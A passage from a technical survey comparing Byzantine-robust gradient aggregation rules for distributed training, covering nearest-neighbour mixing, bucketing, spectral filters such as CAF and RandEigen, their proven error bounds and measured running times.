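| MDA | 0.50 / 1.33 | 8.0 / 75 | 8.0 / 75 |
| SMEA | 0.94 / 3.46 | 1.8 / 24 | 1.8 / 24 |
| Krum, 2026 bounds | 1.97 / 2.73 | 7.8 / 17.5 | 117 / 313 |
| Multi-Krum, m = n − f | 0.54 / 1.82 | 4.4 / 17.3 | 9.3 / 139 |
| CenterwO | 0.75 / 2.00 | 18 / 168 | 18 / 168 |
| MeanwO | 1.15 / 4.24 | 2.7 / 36 | 40 / 720 |
| Trimmed mean | 1.15 / 4.24 | 2.7 / 36 | 40 / 720 |

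MeanwO has the same bounds as the trimmed mean but takes about n times as many operations, so the coefficients alone give no reason to prefer it. Yi and colleagues argue that the trimmed mean wastes information by dropping 2f values in every coordinate, while MeanwO drops f vectors. This could matter for typical gradients, which worst-case coefficients don't describe.

### Nearest-neighbour mixing

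Nearest-neighbour mixing and bucketing change the vectors before another rule aggregates them. In mixing, the server replaces each vector with the average of its n − f nearest vectors, including itself. In the five-point example, all four corners become (1.5, 2) and E becomes (3.75, 5). The coordinate-wise median was 2.5 from the honest average before mixing and equals it afterwards.

Allouah and colleagues proved in *Fixing by Mixing* that mixing changes a rule's coefficient from κ to at most

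κ′ = 8f/(n − f) · (κ + 1)

Mixing makes the honest vectors more alike, but it can also shift their average, because Byzantine vectors may be among the neighbours. The proof shows that the remaining variance and the squared shift together are at most 8f/(n − f) times the original variance.

Mixing lowers κ substantially when f is small. With 100 workers, the median's κ falls from 4.1 to 0.41 when f = 1 and from 4.5 to 2.3 when f = 5. But once f reaches n/9, the factor 8f/(n − f) is at least 1, so the formula can no longer give a lower κ. This is why mixing raised the trimmed mean's proven κ in the earlier example with 17 workers, even though it improved training.

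Mixing takes O(n²d) operations to measure the distances and another O(n²d) to compute n separate averages. If the next rule is Krum or the geometric median, the server can skip most of the averaging. Every mixed vector is a weighted average of the received ones, so the server can compute the distances between mixed vectors from the Gram matrix of the received vectors in at most O(n³) operations. It then only has to build the final output, which takes O(nd). This shortcut doesn't work for the coordinate-wise rules, which operate on the mixed vectors themselves.

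### Bucketing

Karimireddy, He and Jaggi proposed bucketing, the random averaging in groups of s described earlier, for workers with different data. It resembles the median of means that Chen and colleagues analysed in 2017. With N training examples in total, the method Chen and colleagues analysed has an error in the final parameters of order √(df/N), compared with √(d/N) without faults. They note that the extra √f may not be fundamental.

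The averaging takes only O(nd) operations and reduces the variance of the honest averages roughly s-fold in expectation. As in the median of means, f Byzantine workers can spoil f buckets, so s can be at most n/(2f), rounded down. With 20 workers and f = 4, this allows buckets of two, but with 35 workers and f = 14 it limits s to 1, which rules out bucketing.

With 100 workers, f = 5 and buckets of five, Krum receives 20 averages, of which five may be bad, so its κ rises from 6.3 to 9 (using the 2023 formula). The variance falls to about a fifth, so the expected squared error is at most about twice the original honest variance. Mixing guarantees a κ of 3.1 for the same workers.

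The bucketing figure holds only on average over the shuffles. Allouah and colleagues point out that an unlucky shuffle can put identical honest vectors in the same bucket, which leaves the variance unchanged. Krum's bound for a step with such a shuffle would be 9, worse than without bucketing. Training runs have many steps, and Byzantine workers can do the most damage on those with unlucky shuffles.

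### When n² becomes expensive

Computing all the distances takes about n²d multiplications and additions. By a standard estimate, computing a language model's gradient takes about six such operations per parameter for each token, a piece of text roughly the size of a word. If the server is as fast as one worker, the distances take as long as a gradient once n² is six times the number of tokens each worker processes per step. That is about 245 workers with 10,000 tokens each, or 2,450 workers with a million tokens each. With a few dozen workers, computing the distances takes little time compared with training unless the batches are tiny.

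The quadratic term can also be avoided for larger pools. Yi and colleagues cite a 2018 algorithm by Shyam Narayanan that approximates the smallest ball within a constant factor in O(nd) time, and an older one that reads the vectors as a stream and stores only O(fd) numbers. If such an algorithm finds a ball at most α times too large, their proof gives λ = (1 + √2·α)f/(n − f), so the error stays within a constant factor of the lower limit. In their experiments, they used the simpler quadratic method.

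An even simpler method is to try fewer centres, because the 3f/(n − f) argument above holds as long as at least one of them is an honest vector. Any f + 1 vectors include an honest one, so the server never has to try all n. It can also pick a few centres at random after receiving the vectors. With 1,000 workers and f = 400, the chance that 20 random centres are all Byzantine is about one in 90 million. Using 20 centres takes 20,000 distances instead of 499,500, and the number grows only linearly with n.

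### Comparing the output with all possible averages

*Centroid Approximation for Byzantine-Tolerant Federated Learning* (Cambus, Melnyk and colleagues, 2025) measures a rule's error relative to the radius of the smallest ball containing the average of every group of n − f vectors, rather than the spread of the honest vectors. If exactly f workers are Byzantine, one of these averages is the honest average, but the server can't identify it. The rule's approximation ratio is the distance from its output to the honest average, divided by the ball's radius.

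The centre of the ball is an unsafe output even though its ratio is at most 1. In the five-point example, the ball has centre (2.63, 3.5) and radius 1.88. Its centre is 1.88 from the honest average, while the trimmed mean is 0.8 away. Moving E farther away moves the centre without limit, but the ratio stays at 1 because the radius grows with the error.

Cambus and colleagues therefore add a second condition, box validity, which requires each coordinate of the output to lie within the range of the honest values for that coordinate. The coordinate-wise median and trimmed mean satisfy it. Cambus and colleagues prove that no rule with box validity can guarantee a ratio below the smaller of √((n − f)/f) and √d, and that an existing algorithm achieves 2√(min(n, d)). These bounds come from the paper's introduction because the abstract omits some of the square roots. For 20 workers, f = 4 and a large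 model, the lower bound is 2 and the algorithm achieves 8.9, so the best achievable ratio is still unknown.

### What scoring by distance misses

MeanwO's κ is close to SMEA's, but its κ_w is 22 times as high with 20 workers and 30 times as high with 35. A squared distance adds up the differences in all directions. Honest gradients that differ a little in many directions are therefore far apart, and Byzantine vectors can be equally far from them while all pointing the same way.

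The effect appears in the earlier example, which has 16 honest vectors in 15 dimensions and four Byzantine workers that send 2 in every coordinate. The squared distance between any two honest vectors is 32, but the honest vector with 1 in every coordinate has a squared distance of only 15 to each Byzantine vector. It therefore has the lowest score, 412, compared with 480 for the other honest vectors.

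| Rule | Distance from the honest average |
|---|---|
| Krum | 3.87 |
| MeanwO | 2.05 |
| CenterwO | 0 or 2.05, depending on how it breaks a tie |
| Plain average | 1.55 |
| Multi-Krum, m = 16 | 0 |
| Mixing, then median | 0 |
| MDA and SMEA | 0 |

MeanwO does worse than the plain average here because it centres its group on the vector nearest to the four Byzantine vectors and includes all four. Multi-Krum uses the same scores but leaves out the Byzantine vectors because they score 884 each. Mixing works because the other 15 honest vectors have only honest neighbours and all become exactly zero.

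The server can compute SMEA from the pairwise distances alone, so the distances contain enough information to prevent this. The score loses that information by adding the distances together.

Another weakness affects every rule that looks for a tight group. Yi and colleagues consider 11 workers with f = 5, where seven honest vectors surround the origin and four Byzantine vectors sit off-centre among them. The tightest group of six includes the Byzantine vectors and leaves out honest ones, so its average is farther from the truth than the plain average. But the same set of vectors could have honest ones in the middle and Byzantine ones around them, and then the tight group would be the better choice. No rule that uses only the vectors can beat the plain average in both cases. Yi and colleagues therefore also tested a version in which the server proposes two updates, one from inside the tight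 group and one from outside it, and the workers vote after testing both on new data.

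## Spectral filtering and random projection

Spectral filtering finds the direction in which the received vectors vary most and removes the vectors that lie far out along it. It can detect coordinated Byzantine vectors that distance scores can miss. It does this without comparing subsets, and its proven bound on worst-direction error is close to SMEA's.

### Why a coordinated shift raises the variance

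In *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics*, Diakonikolas and Kane (2019) explain why the server doesn't have to identify every bad vector. If honest vectors have a variance of 1 in each of d directions, they typically lie about √d from their average. An attacker can place bad vectors at the same distance, so distance doesn't distinguish them from honest ones. If the bad vectors point in random directions, they largely cancel out and do little harm. To move the average far, they have to share a direction, which raises the variance in that direction.

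From here on, ε stands for the share of the vectors that are Byzantine. Suppose that in some direction the average of the Byzantine vectors lies a distance D from the average of the honest ones. The overall average then shifts by εD, and the variance in that direction is at least ε(1 − ε)D². It follows that

shift² ≤ ε/(1 − ε) · (variance in that direction)

If the variance is small in every direction, the plain average must be close to the honest average. The bound on the distance between them does not contain the dimension d.

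The earlier example had 16 honest vectors in 15 dimensions, with a variance of 1 in each dimension, and four Byzantine workers that sent 2 in every coordinate. Here ε is 0.2 and D is 7.7, so the average shifts by 1.55. The variance of all 20 vectors is 10.4 in the direction of the Byzantine vectors and 0.8 in every perpendicular direction. For a variance of 10.4, the inequality allows a shift of at most 1.61.

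### The filter step by step

Diakonikolas and Kane describe a randomized filter that works as follows:

1. Find the direction v in which the remaining vectors have the largest variance.
2. If this variance is below a threshold Γ, stop and return the average of the remaining vectors.
3. Otherwise, give each vector a score equal to its squared distance from the average along v. Keep the highest scores, for a share ε of the vectors, and set the rest to zero.
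4. Remove each vector with a probability equal to its score divided by the highest score, and go back to step 1.

Each round removes at least the vector with the highest score, so the filter eventually stops. It may also remove some honest vectors, but the proof only requires that it remove at least as many Byzantine vectors as honest ones on average. In the example, each Byzantine vector scores 38.4 and the highest honest score is 5.4. With ε = 0.2, only the four Byzantine vectors remain candidates for removal, so the filter removes exactly those four and returns the average of the honest vectors.

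The guarantee also requires the honest vectors to be stable. Suppose we scale the vectors so that the honest distribution has a variance of 1. The honest vectors are (ε, δ)-stable if every group containing at least a share 1 − ε of them meets two conditions in every direction:

- The group's average is within δ of the true mean.
- The group's variance around the true mean is within δ²/ε of 1.

Losing a few honest vectors then does little damage. If the honest distribution has variance at most σ² in every direction, the filter's error is of order σ√ε, and no method can improve on this by more than a constant factor. This result requires at least on the order of d/ε vectors because the error is measured from the mean of the distribution behind the data. A server that only wants the average of the honest vectors it received needs fewer.

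The threshold is harder to provide because the variance of honest gradients changes during training, and the server usually has no clean gradients from which to estimate it. *A Practical and Secure Byzantine Robust Aggregator* reports thresholds between about 4.5 and 9 times the estimated honest variance. If only three Byzantine workers send 2s alongside the 16 honest vectors, the largest variance is 8.8. A threshold of 9 would keep all three of their vectors and leave the average 1.2 from the honest average. In *Being Robust (in High Dimensions) Can Be Practical* (2017), overcautious settings caused a naive implementation of the original filter to remove no outliers in many realistic cases.

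### CAF: a filter without a threshold

Allouah, Guerraoui and Stephan (2025), in *Towards Trustworthy Federated Learning with Untrusted Participants*, avoid the threshold by remembering the best average found so far. Their filter, CAF, needs only f:

1. Give every vector a weight of 1.
2. Compute the weighted average and the direction with the largest weighted variance. If this variance is the smallest so far, record the average.
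3. Score each vector by its squared distance from the average along that direction, and multiply its weight by 1 − score/(highest score).
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the weights add up to less than n − 2f, then return the recorded average.

In the example, the first round reduces the Byzantine weights to 0 and the honest weights to between 0.86 and 0.91. The new weighted average is 0.015 from the honest average. Later rounds only remove honest vectors, which raises the largest variance, so CAF returns this weighted average.

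CAF's guarantee holds for any input and any f below n/2, without a stability condition. The coefficient simplifies to

κ_w = 6f(n − f)/(n − 2f)²

This is the same expression as the trimmed mean's κ, but for CAF it multiplies the variance in the worst direction instead of the total variance. It is 1.5 times SMEA's κ_w for every n and f.

| Rule | κ_w, n = 20 and f = 4 | κ_w, n = 35 and f = 14 | Groups to search |
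|---|---|---|---|
| SMEA | 1.8 | 24 | 4,845 / 2.3 billion |
| CAF | 2.7 | 36 | None |
| MDA | 8.0 | 75 | 4,845 / 2.3 billion |
| Trimmed mean | 40 | 720 | None |

CAF runs in polynomial time and gets most of subset search's advantage over the trimmed mean. SMEA's exhaustive search lowers the proven bound on the distance from the honest average by only another 18%.

Allouah and colleagues give a limit of 2f rounds, arguing that each round sets at least one more weight to zero. But the printed algorithm takes the highest score over all vectors, including those whose weight is already zero, so a round may not set any more weights to zero. Taking the highest score only over vectors with nonzero weight fixes this, and the limit is then 2f + 1 rounds.

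### How RandEigen works

RandEigen, the filter that *A Practical and Secure Byzantine Robust Aggregator* introduces, also works without a variance threshold. It shortens the vectors before it looks for the worst direction:

1. Project each vector from d dimensions to k = log(d)/η², where η is the allowed projection error. The experiments use η = 0.1.
2. Use power iteration to estimate the largest variance of the projected vectors and its direction.
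3. Stop if the largest variance has changed by no more than one part in 100,000 since the previous round.
4. Stop if no more than (1 − 5ε)n vectors remain.
5. Remove each vector with a probability equal to its distance from the average along that direction, divided by the largest such distance. Go back to step 2, for at most 2εn rounds in total.
6. Return the average of the original, full-length vectors that remain.

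The projection multiplies each vector by a d × k matrix of random numbers drawn from a normal distribution, scaled by 1/√k. By the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, if k is large enough, this very probably preserves the distances between all pairs of vectors to within a factor of 1 ± η. The paper also bounds the effect on the removal probabilities. For a model with 2³⁰ parameters, about a billion, the chance that a given vector's removal probability is off by more than 0.11 is at most 7%. For 2¹⁸ parameters, the size of the paper's image models, the same formula gives 48%, so the guarantee is weak for small models.

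Power iteration repeatedly multiplies a random vector by the covariance matrix. Each multiplication scales the vector's component along each eigenvector by the variance in that direction, so the component with the largest variance comes to dominate. In the 20-vector example, the largest variance is 13 times the next one, so each step shrinks the other components at least 13-fold relative to the dominant one. If the largest variances are nearly equal, the direction converges slowly, but the estimate of the largest variance can still be accurate. RandEigen uses about 43 multiplications when k is 2,079.

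The stopping test assumes that the largest variance keeps falling while harmful outliers remain and levels off once they are gone. This suits very large pools better than small ones. With 100 workers, removing one vector typically changes the largest variance by around 1%, a thousand times the tolerance, so one of the other two limits will usually end the run. With ε = 1/12, RandEigen may continue until 58 or fewer vectors remain. At ε = 20%, which the paper also tests, the limit (1 − 5ε)n is zero and doesn't restrict how many vectors are removed.

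Using distances instead of squared distances also makes RandEigen remove more honest vectors. In the 20-vector example without the projection, the first round removes all four Byzantine vectors and an average of 4.75 of the 16 honest ones. With squared distances, it would remove an average of 1.4 honest vectors.

### RandEigen's error bound

The analysis assumes that ε is at most 1/12, which allows one Byzantine worker out of 20 or eight out of 100. It also assumes that the honest vectors are (5ε, δ)-stable with δ = √20 · σ, where σ² is now their largest variance in any direction. Every possible set of honest vectors meets this second condition, because the paper measures stability against the vectors' own average and largest variance, and the limits are loose. Removing five-twelfths of the vectors moves their average by at most 0.85σ in any direction, while the condition allows 4.47σ. The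 limit on variance is similarly loose.

Under these assumptions, the expected distance from the honest average is at most

√20 · (2/ε + 2) · σ

| Corrupted share ε | RandEigen's factor | Best possible order, √ε | Model size at which √d equals the factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/12 | 116 | 0.29 | 13,520 parameters |
| 1/100 | 903 | 0.10 | 816,080 parameters |

The factor grows as the number of Byzantine workers falls, even though fewer Byzantine workers can do less harm. The paper calls the bound near-optimal because it treats ε as a constant and so ignores this growth.

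The growth comes from the step in the proof showing that a round removes at least as many outliers as inliers. This step requires all the inliers to lie on the same side of the overall average. Inliers can be up to 2δ/ε + δ from the honest average, so the argument applies only when the overall average is farther than that from the honest average. The filter may well do much better in practice than this proof guarantees.

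The paper contrasts RandEigen with the median and trimmed mean, whose bounds it gives as order √d. For 2³⁰ parameters, √d is 32,768, so RandEigen's factor is about 280 times smaller at ε = 1/12 and 36 times smaller at 1/100. But the number of workers keeps the trimmed mean's error far below √d, by the earlier argument about √(n − f − 1). The next table gives the proven bounds for 100 workers and a large model, as multiples of σ.

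| Rule | f = 1 | f = 8 |
|---|---|---|
| SMEA | 0.20 | 0.65 |
| CAF | 0.25 | 0.79 |
| Trimmed mean | 2.5 | 7.5 |
| RandEigen | 903 | 121 |

RandEigen's bound is better than the trimmed mean's only with more than about 22,000 workers at ε = 1/12, or about 13 million at ε = 1/100. The proven bound therefore gives a server with a few hundred workers no reason to choose RandEigen over the trimmed mean.

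### Do earlier filters need order nd² operations?

RandEigen's claimed running time is Õ(nd), which is O(nd) ignoring logarithmic factors. The paper describes it as the first robust aggregator with both a near-linear running time and a dimension-independent bound, and says that earlier ones need at least order nd² operations.

Seven years earlier, Cheng, Diakonikolas and Ge (2018) had achieved both in *High-Dimensional Robust Mean Estimation in Nearly-Linear Time*. Their method starts with a guess for the mean and looks for weights that make the vectors' variance around the guess small in every direction. If such weights exist, the weighted average is a good estimate. If not, the method uses the failed attempt to work out roughly where the true mean lies, and moves to a new guess that is closer by a constant factor. The running time is Õ(nd) multiplied by a polynomial in 1/ε. RandEigen may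 still be the first near-linear filter that needs no threshold, because this earlier method is not a filter and assumes at least on the order of d vectors.

The nd² figure can come from building the covariance matrix or from running the filter for many rounds. Filling in the d × d matrix takes on the order of nd² operations. Power iteration avoids this, because the server can multiply the matrix by a vector u without building it. The server computes the inner product of u with each centred vector, then sums the centred vectors weighted by those products, which takes O(nd) operations. Cheng and colleagues still arrive at nd² for the original filter because, under their assumption of more vectors than dimensions, it may need up to order d rounds of about nd operations each.

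In distributed training, n is usually far smaller than d, and the number of rounds depends on f. Allouah and colleagues give a complexity of O(fnd log d) for the version of CAF they ran, which uses power iteration. For fixed f, this is also Õ(nd).

The Gram matrix makes the rounds even cheaper. As with SMEA, the server can find the largest variance λ of m vectors from an m × m matrix of inner products between centred vectors, divided by m. If w is this matrix's top eigenvector, scaled to length 1, then vector i lies at

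√(mλ) · w_i

from the average along the worst direction. The server can therefore read the scores from w without ever computing the direction itself. The only step that depends on the size of the model is building the Gram matrix, in O(n²d). With 100 workers and 2³⁰ parameters, this takes about 5.4 × 10¹² multiplications. Filling in the d × d covariance matrix would take about 10²⁰.

### When random projection saves work

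The following comparison is a calculation made here, not a result from the RandEigen paper. For 2³⁰ parameters and a projection error of 0.1, the formula for k gives

k = ln(2³⁰)/0.1² ≈ 2,079

Projecting n vectors from d dimensions to k takes n · d · k multiplications, while computing their Gram matrix takes about n²d/2. With 100 workers, the projection takes 2.2 × 10¹⁴ multiplications, 41 times as many as the Gram matrix. After centring, the 100 vectors span at most 99 dimensions, so 2,079 dimensions are many more than necessary to represent them.

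The two methods take equal work at about 4,200 workers, and projection takes less beyond that. But power iteration on the original vectors is also an option for a large pool. By the paper's formula, it takes about 105 steps per round, each with about 2·n·d multiplications, so ten rounds take about as much work as the projection. Diakonikolas and Kane report that randomized filters usually finish in a few rounds on real data, so projection probably doesn't save much even then. Faster kinds of random projection exist and would lower these crossover points.

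### Splitting vectors into blocks

Implementations of the older filters often save memory by dividing each vector into blocks of about 1,000 coordinates and filtering every block separately. For a small image model with 2¹⁸ parameters, the full covariance matrix would take 275 gigabytes at four bytes per entry, while the matrix for one block takes 4 megabytes. Splitting weakens the guarantee because the filter limits the error in each block separately, and the errors from many blocks add up.

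RandEigen can still need blocks for large layers. *Watermark Robustness and Radioactivity May Be at Odds in Federated Learning* (Huang, Shao and Baluta, 2025) uses it to aggregate updates from 30 clients fine-tuning small language models. The paper processes most layers whole but splits the largest into 8 or 16 parts to fit on a graphics card with 80 gigabytes of memory. The size of the random matrix is a likely reason. The embedding layer of the smallest model, Pythia-70M, has about 26 million parameters, so at a projection error of 0.1 the matrix would take about 176 gigabytes.

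A server can use the Gram matrix to save memory without filtering the blocks separately. The inner product of two long vectors is the sum of the inner products of their blocks, so the server can load one block at a time, add its contribution to the n × n matrix and discard it. It then runs the filter once, on the finished matrix, and gets the same result as it would with the whole vectors in memory. For Huang and colleagues' 30 clients, the matrix would have had 900 entries.

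## Measured running times

Measured running times depend on implementation and hardware as well as on operation counts. On nearly identical machines, one implementation of the coordinate-wise median ran about as fast as plain averaging, and another ran slower than Multi-Krum. Few measurements of exact subset search exist, and the most detailed ones stop before the number of subsets becomes a problem.

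### Garfield's benchmark

In 2020, Guerraoui and colleagues timed five rules from their Garfield library: averaging, the coordinate-wise median, Multi-Krum, Bulyan and MDA. They used a desktop computer with an Intel Core i7-8700K processor and two Nvidia GeForce GTX 1080 Ti graphics cards. They varied the number of workers with vectors of ten million entries and, in separate runs, varied the vector length with 17 workers.

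The measurements used f = ⌊(n − 3)/4⌋, the largest value Bulyan allows, for all the robust rules. Each point is the average of 21 runs, with a standard deviation of about 1% of that average.

Averaging took about 8 milliseconds with fewer than 15 workers, and its time then grew linearly with the number of workers. The median took about as long throughout. The times for Multi-Krum and Bulyan grew quadratically with the number of workers, as expected from their operation counts. With 17 workers, every rule's time grew linearly with the length of the vectors.

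Much of the 8 milliseconds probably goes to work other than averaging. The vectors were already in the card's memory when the timer started, but the measured time includes copying the result back to the computer's main memory. At the card's rated speed, reading 14 vectors of this length takes just over a millisecond. Copying one vector back takes at least 2.5 milliseconds over the type of connection these machines used. A rule that needs twice as much computation as averaging would therefore look only slightly slower in this benchmark.

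The absolute times are also out of date. Nvidia's H100, a data-centre card from 2022, reads its memory about seven times as fast as the 1080 Ti.

### Where MDA's search would take over

MDA's running time also grew only quadratically in this benchmark, although its operation count has an exponential term. Guerraoui and colleagues explain that n and f were too small for that term to show. With 17 workers, f is 3 and MDA checks only 680 groups.

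The table estimates where the search would start to add noticeably to the running time under Garfield's formula for f. The estimates assume that the program looks up every distance within every group and that each vector has ten million entries.

| Workers n | f | Groups | Lookups in the search | Multiplications for the distances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 | 3 | 680 | 62,000 | 1.4 billion |
| 23 | 5 | 33,649 | 5.1 million | 2.5 billion |
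| 27 | 6 | 296,010 | 62 million | 3.5 billion |
| 31 | 7 | 2.6 million | 730 million | 4.7 billion |
| 35 | 8 | 23.5 million | 8.3 billion | 6.0 billion |
| 39 | 9 | 212 million | 92 billion | 7.4 billion |

The subset search starts to need more operations than the distance calculation at 35 workers. In practice, the search would probably become the slower part with fewer workers, because a graphics card computes distances much faster than one processor core can look them up. If the card reads two vectors from memory for each pair and the core does a billion lookups per second, both parts take about 60 milliseconds at 27 workers. With a more efficient distance calculation, the two times would be equal at fewer than 27 workers.

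Beyond this point, the search time rises steeply. At a billion lookups per second, it is about 8 seconds with 35 workers, 92 seconds with 39, and 17 minutes with 43. MDA would have looked unusable in a benchmark with a few dozen more workers than Garfield's 17.

That result would have applied to full enumeration, though, not to every way of computing MDA. With 43 workers and f = 10, the branching search described earlier needs to test about ten distances, with at most 1,024 branches for each. None of the benchmarks in this section times this kind of search.

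Garfield also favours MDA by using a smaller f than the method allows, since MDA works for any f below n/2. With f as large as possible, the subset search starts to take more work than computing the distances at 28 workers instead of 35, again counting only operations.

### How programming changes the ranking

El-Mhamdi and colleagues timed Multi-Krum and multi-Bulyan on the same models of processor and graphics card as Garfield's, with the same formula for f. They compared both rules with PyTorch's built-in median. With ten million entries per vector, Multi-Krum was faster than the median for up to 17 workers, and multi-Bulyan was faster for up to 15.

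In Garfield's benchmark, the median's running time was close to that of plain averaging, probably because Garfield's median code has almost no conditional branches. Multi-Krum gains less from such optimization because most of its work is computing distances, which graphics cards already do efficiently.

Multi-Krum and multi-Bulyan had a smaller advantage over PyTorch's median on shorter vectors. With a million entries, Multi-Krum was faster than the median for up to 15 workers and multi-Bulyan for up to 13. With 100,000 entries, the limits were 7 for Multi-Krum and 9 for multi-Bulyan. It is odd that multi-Bulyan has the higher limit here, since it includes Multi-Krum's distance calculations and adds further steps. The two numbers may be swapped in the paper.

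El-Mhamdi and colleagues generated their test vectors at random, with every entry between 0 and 1. The choice of values has little effect on the time to compute distances, because the operations are the same for any numbers. It can affect the running time of selection algorithms, whose branches depend on the values, and of rules that repeat a step until a condition is met.

*SpectralKrum* (Tripathi, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) reports more recent timings that reverse the expected order. Each rule ran on an ordinary processor in the Python library NumPy, with ten workers and vectors of about 10,000 entries.

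| Rule | Average time per round |
|---|---|
| Krum | 7 ms |
| Multi-Krum | 8 ms |
| Coordinate-wise median | 29 ms |
| Geometric median | 76 ms |
| Bulyan | 402 ms |
| Trimmed mean | 406 ms |
| SpectralKrum | 1,312 ms |

The trimmed mean took 14 times as long as the median, although sorting the values in each coordinate is enough to compute either. Sorting ten numbers in each of 10,000 coordinates takes a few hundred thousand comparisons, which a compiled program can do in a few milliseconds at most. The trimmed mean took about 41 microseconds per coordinate, which is consistent with a Python program that processes the coordinates one at a time. Bulyan ends with a similar coordinate-wise step and took about the same time as the trimmed mean.

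Tripathi and colleagues call the comparison fair because every rule ran on the same hardware and software. It is a fair comparison of their programs, but it doesn't show that a trimmed mean needs 50 times as much computation as Multi-Krum.

Their running time for the geometric median also depends on the number of passes the program makes, which they don't list among their settings. Pillutla and colleagues used three passes in their training experiments, while Ruan and colleagues used 50 per aggregation to make the approximation error negligible. Apart from fixed overhead, 50 passes would take about 17 times as long as three.

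Encryption also changes the relative running times. *PRoVeFL* times Krum, the trimmed mean and two simpler methods with 10 to 200 clients, while keeping the updates private. The server can't use quickselect because the algorithm's branches depend on values the server can't read. PRoVeFL uses Batcher's odd-even mergesort, which compares the same positions in the same order for any input.

This method needs many more comparisons than quickselect, but far fewer than comparing every pair. For 128 clients, it takes 1,471 comparisons per coordinate, while comparing every pair would take 8,128. PRoVeFL describes the trimmed mean as inherently quadratic in the number of clients, which overstates the cost even for its own private computation.

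### Aggregation as part of a training step

A slow aggregation rule matters less if computing the gradients takes much longer. Damaskinos, El Mhamdi and colleagues, in *AGGREGATHOR* (2019), measured this with 19 workers and one server, each with two eight-core Intel Xeon processors and a 10-gigabit network connection. They built their system on TensorFlow and trained an image classifier with 1.75 million parameters, setting f to 4. No worker misbehaved, so the results show how much the protection slows training when there is no attack.

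Standard TensorFlow reached half of its final accuracy in 189 seconds. Multi-Krum took 19% longer and Bulyan 43% longer. Plain averaging inside AggregaThor took 7% longer than standard TensorFlow, so the framework itself accounts for some of the delay. Compared with AggregaThor's own averaging, Multi-Krum took about 11% longer and Bulyan about 34% longer.

Damaskinos and colleagues also measured aggregation's share of total running time, which was 27% for Multi-Krum, 35% for the median and 52% for Bulyan. The median was again slower than Multi-Krum, although it needs fewer operations.

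These shares seem too large for the slowdowns. If the rest of a step took the same time as in standard TensorFlow, a 27% share would make each step 37% longer, and a 52% share 108% longer. Either the rest of the step took less time than in standard TensorFlow, or training needed fewer steps to reach the target accuracy.

Aggregation took less time relative to training for ResNet-50, a larger image model, because computing its gradients took much longer than aggregating them. A higher f made both Multi-Krum and Bulyan faster, because Multi-Krum then adds up fewer distances for each vector and Bulyan runs fewer rounds of selection.

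Damaskinos and colleagues also timed Draco, which protects training by having several workers compute the same gradients and comparing the results. Draco needs 2f + 1 times as many gradient computations, or nine times when f = 4. It processed at most a tenth as many batches per second as the TensorFlow-based systems. All the aggregation rules they tested therefore slowed training much less than duplicating the gradients did.

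### Garfield's overhead breakdown

Garfield's whole-system experiments cover six image models with 80,000 to 129 million parameters. The TensorFlow experiments used 18 workers, three of which could be Byzantine, and up to six servers. Each machine had two ten-core Intel Xeon processors and two 10-gigabit network connections. The PyTorch experiments used ten workers, three of which could again be Byzantine, and up to three servers, with two graphics cards per machine.

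With one trusted server and robust aggregation, the overhead compared with the standard framework ranged from 69% to 492% on ordinary processors and from 5% to 219% on graphics cards. For ResNet-50 on ordinary processors, communication made up 75% to 86% of the overhead and robust aggregation less than 11%. Computing the gradients took about 1.6 seconds per step in every configuration.

Robust rules do not inherently require the large share of time spent on communication. With a single server, each worker sends one gradient per step, as it would for plain averaging. But Garfield replaces TensorFlow's built-in communication with its own, because the original lets any machine run code on the others. The replacement has to convert data between formats and copy it in memory, which Guerraoui and colleagues report takes a noticeable amount of time.

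A second comparison supports this explanation. Guerraoui and colleagues also built a system that tolerates server crashes by running several copies of the server. It used plain averaging, yet its overhead was 83% to 537% on ordinary processors and 7% to 286% on graphics cards. On every model, it was slower than the single-server system with robust aggregation.

The 11% figure also doesn't apply to subset search, because by the paper's stated defaults the TensorFlow experiments used Bulyan and the PyTorch experiments used Multi-Krum. Raising f with a fixed number of workers had almost no effect on speed in these experiments, but it would have increased the number of groups with MDA.

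A robust rule can also look faster than it is when a paper reports part of its running time separately. *FL-OA* (2026) compares several defences with 30 devices per round and finds that all of them have about the same aggregation time as plain averaging. But it reports auditing time separately, including for Krum. Krum's audit presumably includes computing and comparing the distances, which is most of the rule's computation. These server times also exclude data transmission.

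### RandEigen's speedups

*A Practical and Secure Byzantine Robust Aggregator* reports that RandEigen, its randomized spectral filter, is about 15 times as fast as earlier filters at d = 1,000 and over 300 times as fast above d = 8,000. Here d is the chunk size C, the number of coordinates the baseline filters process at a time, not the number of model parameters. The different speedups come from changing C.

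The tests used an image classifier with about 260,000 parameters, trained by 100 clients. The server had an Nvidia V100, a data-centre graphics card from 2017. RandEigen took about 2.4 seconds per step, and the last column of the table is calculated from that figure.

| Chunk size C | Baseline time per step | Baseline time ÷ RandEigen time |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 35 s | 15 |
| 2,000 | 77 s | 32 |
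| 3,000 | 112 s | 47 |
| 4,000 | 172 s | 72 |
| 5,000 | 263 s | 110 |

If the baseline's running time keeps growing with the square of the chunk size C, the speedup passes 300 when C is about 8,300. The speedup grows because the baseline gets slower while RandEigen's running time stays the same.

Using larger chunks is fair to the baseline because RandEigen processes the whole vector at once, and a baseline with chunks of 8,000 is closer to it in protection than one with chunks of 1,000.

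The more important limitation is that both baselines build a C × C covariance matrix for each chunk. A filter that uses the Gram matrix would avoid this. For 100 clients and this model, it would need about 1.3 billion multiplications, followed by calculations on a 100 × 100 matrix. A V100 can do trillions of multiplications per second, so one step would probably take a small fraction of a second. *A Practical and Secure Byzantine Robust Aggregator* doesn't time such a filter, so its results don't establish that random projection is the fastest way to filter whole vectors.

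Plain averaging took less than 0.01 seconds in the same experiments. RandEigen therefore took more than 200 times as long, even though both have close to linear running times in theory. The tables don't include the median, the trimmed mean or the geometric median, which are the rules that RandEigen would replace.

The paper also reports times for BERT, a language model with about 134 million parameters, trained by 20 clients. Each step should involve about 100 times as many numbers as in the image experiment, but RandEigen took 1.6 to 1.8 seconds, less than for the small image model. The baselines took 35 to 38 seconds, about the same as before.

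At the rate measured for the image model, the baseline would need about an hour per step to aggregate all of BERT, even allowing for fewer rounds with 20 clients. Three of the printed BERT times (37.68, 37.47 and 36.43 seconds) also match entries for the image model to the hundredth of a second. Either the server aggregated only a small part of BERT, or some figures were copied by mistake. The paper's plot for the image model is better evidence that RandEigen's time grows almost linearly with the number of parameters.

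### Subset search in ByzFL

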